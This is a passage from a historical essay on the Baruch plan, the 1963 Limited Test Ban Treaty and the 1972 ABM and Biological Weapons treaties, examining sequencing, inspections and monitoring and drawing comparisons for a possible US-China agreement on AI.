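The order of steps in Baruch's plan gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto. American officials could study the survey of Soviet uranium, decide that the system was inadequate and withdraw, keeping their bombs and knowing more about what the Soviet Union could build. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda* complained that the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

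Gromyko's sequence would have left the United States vulnerable. According to a history of the talks by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, American forces were demobilising quickly while large Soviet armies remained in Europe, and Washington saw the bomb as the deterrent against them. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union had secretly built one, the Americans could have used their know-how to start again, but without inspectors they might not have found out until it was too late.

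Breaking the process into smaller steps would not easily have solved this. The Soviet Union's main asset was information, and it couldn't take back the location of a mine once inspectors had seen it, while the United States could scrap half its bombs and still have a monopoly. American officials did consider looser sequences, including a State Department plan from December 1945 that would have let one stage begin before the previous one had finished. Restricted Data's *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012) reproduces a memo in which Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, analysed whether the United States should stop making bombs immediately. A halt would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, but Moscow would have needed inspectors in American plants to confirm it, and Washington would have wanted the same access in return.

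Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto instead. Acheson and Wallace thought this was a mistake. Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, and a veto at the UN would not stop them. But Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

### Stalin's bomb and Truman's monopoly

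For decades historians could say little about what Stalin wanted. David Holloway, who wrote a history of Stalin and the bomb, told the Nuclear Museum that he had relied on official statements, opaque military writing and American government information until Soviet sources opened up in the late 1980s. His later paper for the Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, examines cables from Stalin's files. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not address international control. He proposed adding inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved within two days.

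Holloway is cautious about reading the cables as a sign of flexibility, because Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb and also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Offering a reasonable alternative helped deny that gain without slowing the Soviet programme. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

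In the structural reading, any Soviet leader would have had good reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Inspectors would have entered a closed state whose government feared what outsiders might see. They would have learned where its atomic plants were, at a time when some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a Soviet physicist advising Gromyko's delegation expected any control agency to be American in reality. The transparency-security trade-off was extreme here, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet state's existence.

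The psychological reading gives more weight to Stalin himself. Holloway told American Experience, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, that Stalin and those around him saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. Stalin seems to have had little fear of the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets. In November 1945 his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, reported that Soviet agents had gone to Copenhagen to get information about the bomb from Bohr, on the pretext of looking for stolen equipment. The report, which the Wilson Center (1945) has published, gives Bohr's support for international scientific exchange as grounds for approaching him.

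American leaders had their own reasons not to hurry. Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed that the United States and Britain could buy up the world's good uranium. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, so they were nearly right. But Groves controlled access to the secret information, and Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to him. Military planners also overestimated the American arsenal, assuming in January 1946 that they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

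A better estimate of Soviet progress might not have made Truman more willing to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could instead have strengthened the case for a preventive attack. In terms of the race game, Bohr and Stimson wanted leaders to raise their danger estimates, whereas Bush and Conant forecast how long the American lead would last. A president who learned that the lead was short but still thought an arms race was tolerable could have raced harder.

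Wallace practised something close to what Robert Wright now calls cognitive empathy. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a July 1946 letter to Truman, Wallace (1946) asked how things would look to Americans if Russia had a monopoly on the bomb, long-range bombers, and bases near the American coast. He traced Soviet distrust to a thousand years of invasions and urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with a definite sequence of steps. His account of how American actions looked from Moscow fits what Holloway later found, but a fairer sequence might still not have satisfied Stalin, who by then wanted his own bomb. Truman later asked Wallace to resign.

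### What other leaders might have done

Some important beliefs changed before the balance of power did. Stimson came to support international control of the bomb in 1945, and so did the secretary of state, James Byrnes, after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. No agreement followed, but this is only modest evidence against the psychological explanation, because Stalin had not changed his mind. In early 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying and disputes over Iran and Turkey hardened American opinion. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the spy scandal made giving up the monopoly "political suicide" for Truman, according to a review in Times Higher Education. The reviewer adds that Moscow had no one like Stimson.

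Wallace is the obvious alternative to Truman. He was vice president until January 1945, so he would have become president if Roosevelt had died three months earlier. He would probably have offered Moscow better terms than Baruch did, but he would have faced the same spy scandal and needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Roosevelt is a less promising candidate because he had already rejected Bohr's proposal. Craig and Radchenko think that Truman was at first more open to cooperation than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

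Replacing Stalin might have mattered more. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. The men who succeeded him in 1953 tested a hydrogen bomb, but they had inherited a nuclear arsenal and the Cold War, so their choices are weak evidence of what new leaders would have done in 1945. On the American side, James Chace argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that Stimson and Acheson's original approach might well have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe disagree, calling the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of its causes would each have been enough to produce it.

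The most favourable plausible pair is therefore Wallace and a successor to Stalin. They might have managed Stimson's exchange of promises or some sharing of science. They seem much less likely to have agreed to international ownership of atomic plants, because the Soviet Union would still have had to open up first or the United States to disarm first. Probably no plausible pair would have signed a monitored ban in 1946, although nobody can say with much confidence what an unknown Soviet leader would have accepted.

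The two drafts also suggest that circumstances mattered more than personality. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and Baruch's concessions to private industry suited Congress, which had to approve any treaty. Baruch's personality played a larger part in the fight over the veto. A different negotiator might have dropped that fight, but the dispute over which side should go first would have remained.

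### How far the comparison with AI goes

A country that leads in AI has the same reason to delay its concessions as the United States had in 1946. Trump made much the same point in 2026 when he said that a leader in the race does not open up. If a treaty began with a survey of chips and data centres, China would be in something like the Soviet position, because Washington could learn from the survey how well its export controls were working before it had given up anything.

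The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI. China already trains powerful models, so both countries could stop some of their AI work on the same day, which was impossible with nuclear weapons in 1946. Both also have nuclear weapons now, so a mistake in the order of steps would be less likely to leave either defenceless. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the worst dangers of AI are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Even Hiroshima did not frighten Stalin into restraint, so a visible disaster may be less persuasive than people hope.

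People also draw opposite lessons about how ambitious a first agreement should be. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Craig and Radchenko's account, half-measures against the bomb would have protected nobody. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) points instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957 to carry out partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency was much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed and did not stop the superpowers from building thousands of bombs, but governments could accept it.

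Extra nuclear weapons also add little value once a country has enough to retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore deter an American attack without building as many bombs as the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which greater AI capability stops bringing an advantage, so the side that is behind may never feel secure enough to negotiate as an equal.

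## The nuclear test ban of 1963: an agreement after a crisis

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs to give up. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons and could stop testing them on the same day. They negotiated for almost five years without a treaty, then signed one in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. This sequence suggests that a frightening event can change leaders' minds and make an agreement possible. If so, the alarm over Claude Mythos in 2026 may be a milder equivalent of the missile crisis for AI.

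### From Geneva to Moscow

Fallout made testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how President Dwight Eisenhower came to favour a halt to testing, partly to improve the American image abroad, but hesitated to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to continue.

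Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks that October and suspended their tests. By May 1960 they had agreed on most of a treaty. That month the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit where leaders hoped to settle the rest collapsed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

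In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby recalls that the Soviet Union rejected both at once. He worked on the talks at the agency, which President John F. Kennedy had set up in 1961.

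Two months later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they could now settle the "far simpler question" of testing, and offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy wanted more, and talks in New York in January 1963 failed.

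The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Kennedy to try again, and in April they offered to send envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted in May, with many complaints. On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban and announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, for the first time, he accepted a limited ban without asking for a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, basing it on the limited draft of August 1962. On 5 August the three governments signed the treaty, usually known as the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty.

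### Three inspections or seven

The total ban had failed mainly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

| Date | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| November 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| Early 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |

Khrushchev thought he was offering what Washington had already said it would accept. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had discussed inspections with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York in the autumn of 1962. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted that he had asked for eight to ten and had flatly refused two or three. But when Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number, Dean did not deny it and explained what he had meant. He wrote this account after the dispute had become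 public, when he had his own reputation to protect.

A second possible source of confusion was a remark attributed to Kennedy's science adviser. Rusk, the American secretary of state, recorded in his *Memorandum of Conversation* what Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and campaigner against testing, had heard in Moscow. A Soviet official told Cousins that the adviser had said two or three inspections would be enough, and that Soviet leaders now felt "hoodwinked".

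Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes a six-hour conversation in April 1963 in which Cousins eventually got Khrushchev to accept that there had been an honest misunderstanding. This helped revive the talks but did not bring the two sides' numbers any closer.

Seismology could not settle the matter, because a small underground explosion and a small earthquake can look much the same on a seismograph. In late 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded from new data that telling them apart would be much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. A country that cheated might also muffle an explosion by setting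 it off in a large cavern.

Dean explained to Kuznetsov that the American figures assumed one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 such events a year in the Soviet Union, which implied 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which implied 20. Better instruments had since allowed Washington to ask for fewer inspections.

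A simple calculation shows why neither side could prove its number right. Suppose that 60 events in a year were unidentified, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that they always recognised a nuclear test when they visited the site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
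| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Intelligence about suspicious sites would improve these odds. Whether a 23% chance of exposure would deter a government depends on what it would gain by cheating and lose if caught. Daley, who draws a warning for AI from the episode, calls the proposed quotas of three and seven inspections political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

American officials disagreed about this among themselves. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfectly monitored one, and Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. But he believed the Senate would never approve a treaty with only two or three when the United States had recently asked for twenty, and Goodby thinks he was right.

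Khrushchev had a different reason to keep the number low. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy seems not to have grasped this. In his December reply, published as Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, he said he was not sure he fully understood the Soviet difficulty with inspections. More cognitive empathy might have helped him understand the refusal, but it would not have removed the reason for it. The transparency-security trade-off was real, and Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union.

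The limited treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required them.

### What the crisis did to the two leaders

Both men wrote or spoke as if the crisis had affected them deeply. "Of course I was scared", Khrushchev said in December 1962. He later told Cousins that he had asked his military advisers whether they could assure him that holding firm would not kill 500 million people, and that they had looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. Kennedy wrote to him that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons fully realised how much destruction the weapons could cause.

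Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that Khrushchev became more cautious after the crisis mainly because of fear. In laboratory experiments, frightened people take fewer risks if they believe they have some control over the danger. Cohen argues that leaders who have expected nuclear war within hours or days react in the same way. After October 1962, Khrushchev did not send missiles back to Cuba, stopped issuing ultimatums over Berlin and made concessions on the test ban. The balance of power had hardly changed, so in Cohen's view it cannot explain his caution.

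This is better evidence about threats than about treaties. The concession on inspections was not new. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) dates the Soviet offer of three inspections to July 1960. The crisis may still have helped revive the offer after a year of Moscow refusing all inspections. Dean recalled Kuznetsov suggesting two or three in late October 1962, during the crisis or just after it. But however frightened Khrushchev was, he would not go above three, and he kept rejecting the limited ban until late spring 1963.

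A frightened leader may also conclude that his country needs more weapons. The historian James Cameron writes in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in November 1962 that the United States had got its way in Cuba because its forces were superior, and that the West should therefore strengthen them. Kennedy was reassuring a nervous ally, so he may not have said everything he thought. Still, his argument fits the treaty he signed, which did not remove any weapons.

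Baglione's *To Agree or Not to Agree* explains superpower arms control without relying on fear. It focuses on individual leaders' goals and strategies, and on their ability to make these national policy. It contrasts the inconclusive talks between Khrushchev and Eisenhower with the compromise between Khrushchev and Kennedy. The contrast is persuasive on the American side. Eisenhower let his divided administration hold him back. Kennedy created an agency to promote arms control, and he sent his envoy to Moscow even though the military chiefs had each said that the limited treaty was not in the national interest. Goodby also believes that there would have been no treaty in 1963 without Kennedy's personal intervention, though he had worked for the agency Kennedy founded, which gave him some reason to admire the president.

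The change of American president explains less about the Soviet decision. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it. Khrushchev was still the Soviet leader when he accepted one in 1963, so his change of mind needs explaining.

### Germany, China and the Senate

Cameron looks for the answer in the interests of the two great powers. Drawing on the work of another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, he argues that Moscow feared that a West Germany with nuclear weapons might try to overturn Germany's division. A ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for any signatory without nuclear weapons to develop them. In their exchanges over the treaty, American and Soviet officials implicitly linked West Germany's nuclear status to the security of West Berlin. West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone,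 and the city would be safer if West Germany did without one.

Even Cameron gives Cuba some role, writing that failure there persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course. Khrushchev changed his belief about what threats could achieve, and a Soviet leader with stronger nerves could have learned the same from that defeat.

China gave both governments another reason to agree. Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger and hoped a treaty would help prevent it or at least isolate Beijing. His envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev also wanted to use the ban against the Chinese. According to the Wilson Center, Khrushchev scheduled the negotiations for mid-July, when a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for talks about the two Communist parties' ideological quarrel. But Khrushchev didn't respond to Harriman's hint at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and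 he argued that a nuclear China would be more restrained.

China and France both refused to sign, and both tested in the atmosphere in the years that followed. Mao Zedong and Charles de Gaulle had very different beliefs, but both led countries that still needed tests to catch up with the superpowers, which had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The structural explanation predicts this pattern well.

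Domestic politics also favoured a limited ban, which stopped the fallout that alarmed the public but let the weapons laboratories keep working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, endorsed it once Kennedy had met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. McNamara told senators that the ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

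### Timing and terms

Monitoring may explain the treaty's terms, but the dates only loosely fit the idea that the crisis explains its timing. If fear had been enough, Khrushchev could have accepted the limited draft that was already available in the winter of 1962. Instead he spent months quarrelling over inspections, and in April 1963 the American ambassador still found him full of recriminations. By July the Soviet quarrel with China was reaching its peak, and Kennedy had given his speech. The crisis probably made Khrushchev want an agreement with the West, but these later events explain at least as well why he accepted this one that summer.

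The difficulty of monitoring underground tests partly explains why the treaty left them out, but not why Khrushchev became willing to sign, since both sides could already monitor an atmospheric ban when he refused one in 1962. Another reason for the exemption was that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs opposed any treaty that did not leave the United States free to carry out some tests, so even perfect monitoring would not have satisfied them.

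Other plausible American presidents would probably have signed the treaty once Khrushchev accepted it. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's vice president, made reducing the risk of nuclear war his highest ambition in foreign policy when he took office that November, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). It is less clear that Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election, would have signed. Jacobson and Stein report that Eisenhower planned to announce the resumption of testing if Nixon won, to spare him an unpopular decision. Nixon might not have pursued a ban as persistently as Kennedy and Macmillan did, but a limited ban had support in the military and Congress in 1962, and he would have had little reason to refuse it.

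It is harder to say that another Soviet leader would have made the agreement in Khrushchev's place. The official who spoke to Cousins warned that Soviet policy would change sharply if Khrushchev had nothing to show for his approach to the West. This suggests that others in Moscow were less keen on agreement, although the official had reason to tell an American go-between this whether or not it was true. Any Soviet leader would have worried about West Germany, and the men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 kept to the treaty, but they might not have taken the political risk of negotiating it.

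The 1963 treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout from them, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where testing continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. The New York Review of Books later called the 1963 treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion", which is too harsh given the end of atmospheric testing.

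## The missile defence and biological weapons treaties of 1972

The 1963 treaty limited where the superpowers could test nuclear weapons but not how many they could build. In the spring of 1972 they signed two more agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred each from building a nationwide defence against the other's nuclear missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was open to all countries, banned an entire class of weapons.

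Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were in power when both treaties were signed. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, and American satellites detected the one serious Soviet violation. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, and for more than 15 years nobody outside the country could prove it. Because the leaders were the same, the comparison helps to show how much depended on the weapons and on how well each side could monitor them.

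### Why defences can drive an arms race

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming missiles. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that Soviet officials in the 1960s considered defence moral and offence immoral. American scientists concluded the opposite, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. The victim could still retaliate with 200, which should be enough to deter the attack. Then one country builds defences that can shoot down 150 warheads, so only 50 would get through. To land 200 again, its rival needs 350 to survive a surprise attack, and must therefore own 1,750. The country with the defences now faces 750 extra warheads, which gives it a reason to build more warheads and defences.

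Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. In the example, they would stop only 15% of an all-out attack by 1,000 warheads, but 75% of a retaliation by the 200 that survived a first strike. They are most useful to the side that strikes first, so each side has more reason to fear that the other is about to attack.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, used the arms race argument when he defended the treaty to Congress in June 1972. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), the danger was greater because both countries would soon be able to put several warheads on one missile, making a defence easier to overwhelm.

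The theory has not predicted events well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a critic of the treaty, points out that the treaty's supporters told the Senate it would lead the Soviet Union to stop deploying more long-range missiles. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing rapidly after 1972. It might have grown faster without the treaty, but probably not by much. For the two explanations of agreement, however, it matters whether Soviet leaders believed the theory when they signed, not whether it was correct.

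### From Glassboro to Moscow

The Soviet Union had already started building missile defences around Moscow when an American official first suggested a ban to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in January 1964. The best-known Soviet refusal came in June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson brought McNamara, who was still defence secretary, to argue against defences.

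The State Department's account, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin objected to limiting missile defences separately from offensive weapons. He told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension. When McNamara proposed limits on both kinds, Kosygin said he would agree if the two sides considered them together. He kept returning to a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which he found shocking. Two days later he added that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was more direct over lunch, replying that the Soviet Union needed defences against American missiles, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*.

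Dobrynin later told an American official that it had been a mistake to have McNamara present at Glassboro. According to the record, held by the National Security Archive, he also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, with the military opposed.

Kosygin's position made sense for the weaker side. Another Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, whom Nazarkin quotes, explains that the United States had a huge advantage in offensive weapons while the Soviet Union was making progress in defences. A limit on defences alone would have stopped the Soviet Union in the area where it was doing well.

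Three years later the two governments had largely swapped positions. The Soviet Union had nearly matched the number of American missile launchers. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and in April 1970 the Americans proposed, among other things, that each side defend only its capital. The Soviet delegation showed interest at once and confirmed its acceptance that August. When the wider talks stalled, the Soviet Union pressed for an agreement on defences alone, while the United States insisted on dealing with offensive missiles at the same time. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974. A separate interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

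### Did scientists change Soviet minds?

One explanation for the Soviet change is that Soviet leaders learned new ideas from abroad. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that a group of American experts developed the theory of arms control and persuaded their own government of it, and that the theory then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. He presents this as a challenge to theories that explain international change by the balance of power. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista concludes from Russian archives and interviews that contacts across borders were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

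The main route was the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reviews Evangelista's evidence and finds it strong where it concerns the scientists themselves. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case against defences. Later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who knew him before and after credited the meetings. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter from the 1980s in which Soviet scientists told American colleagues much the same. The Soviet scientists were asking those colleagues to take up the issue again, so they had some reason to be generous with credit.

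The evidence that these scientists changed Soviet policy is much weaker. They had access to Brezhnev and Kosygin, but almost no record survives of what they told the two leaders. Soviet officials started using the American argument, but they may have done so only to make bargaining easier. They could also have learned it from American officials, since McNamara had made his case to Kosygin in person.

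Soviet leaders may have decided that their defences would never work. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had greatly scaled back its plans to defend Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. If so, Soviet leaders gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty, and they could have signed it without believing that defences were dangerous. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that enough Soviet optimism about defences remained for the scientists' warnings to be decisive.

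*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) distinguishes simple learning, in which leaders find better means to the goals they already have, from complex learning, in which they change the goals. A Soviet leader who concluded that his interceptors would miss had learned in the simple sense, whereas one who decided that his country was safer if American missiles could reach it had learned in the complex sense. A leader could have signed the treaty after either kind of learning. However, Cameron notes that the technological arms race continued through the 1970s and 1980s. This is evidence against complex learning on both sides, because governments that had signed mainly for stability would have had good reason to restrain the race.

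### Did the Soviet Union fear losing the race?

The rival explanation is that American technology gave Soviet leaders a reason to sign. In March 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over money for its first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a system far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. If Soviet leaders believed this too, a treaty would spare them a race they expected to lose. Adler himself lists the American technological edge among their reasons for signing, along with the hope of spending less on weapons.

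Soviet negotiators expressed concern about Safeguard in Helsinki, and Nixon and Kissinger treated it as a bargaining chip. But the Soviet Union had already agreed to hold talks in the summer of 1968, a year before Agnew's vote, so the vote can't have led to that decision. The dates don't rule out fear as a motive, because Sentinel, an earlier and lighter American system, may have influenced the Soviet Union's decision.

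The Soviet Union also had little reason to fear Safeguard. Two of Kissinger's staff reported in January 1971 that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence would, against the worst attack they expected by 1979. Congress was reluctant to pay for more sites. In March 1971 the Americans proposed that they should have four sites and the Soviet Union one. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd, asked sharp but good-natured questions about it, and held out for equal numbers. They might have accepted unequal numbers if their government had been desperate to stop Safeguard.

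Soviet leaders could still have worried about what Safeguard might become, and Nixon hoped they would. The two explanations can also be combined. A leader who doubts his own defences and suspects that the other side's defences will improve has a good reason to sign, whether or not anyone has taught him a theory of stability.

### One treaty, several purposes

The Americans who supported the treaty didn't agree on what it was for. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes officials who wanted stability from those who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who led the delegation at the talks, thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought they were an American strength. But when Congress made it clear in 1969 that it would pay for only two sites,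 they began to favour a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviet Union to the same number.

They also shaped the treaty's terms. A complete ban would have been easier to monitor, since any test would have been a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. Research on more advanced defences remained legal. Officials on Laird and Packard's side insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, despite objections from the Soviet delegates and from Americans who wanted permanent limits. President George W. Bush used the clause in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. For those who had wanted an advantage, the treaty had served its purpose by holding back Soviet defences while American technology matured.

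Kissinger's own reasons are hard to determine. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. By 1972 he was telling Congress that limits on defences would slow the arms race. In between, the White House had offered the capital-only limit, perhaps expecting a Soviet refusal that would help it win money for Safeguard. In 1971 Kissinger said of the American decision to accept that limit, "I can't understand how it happened". His 1972 argument to Congress looks like the kind of rationalisation Jervis warned about.

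An agreement on AI might draw on a similar coalition. An official who wants to preserve the American lead and a scientist who fears losing control of AI could both support a cap on Chinese and American training runs. The official would have less reason to keep to the cap once it began to hold the United States back.

### What satellites could see

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors, but satellites could photograph the very large radars that a nationwide defence needs, which take years to build. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. The negotiators worried more about equipment with two possible uses. An early-warning radar might also guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The treaty also barred both sides from upgrading ordinary anti-aircraft missiles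 to shoot down ballistic missiles.

These rules made cheating visible. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He didn't make this depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. American officials saw little military use for the weapons, because germs take days to work, the weather makes them unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also had a reason to discourage other countries from having biological weapons, which are cheaper than nuclear ones and could let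 a poor country threaten a rich one.

The decision was popular, but it was fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a state with hostile aims might also give up weapons it considered useless, especially if it kept its nuclear arsenal. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet programme and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work better.

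Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped this condition in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

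Biological weapons would have been far harder to monitor than missile defences. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and it fits inside an ordinary building. Biotechnology is therefore in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where arms control almost always fails. Inspectors would have needed access to laboratories and drug companies, and governments that saw little value in the weapons had little reason to press for it.

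The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and it expanded the programme after signing the treaty that banned them. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. The government set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide much of the work, which came to involve tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

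### The case against signing

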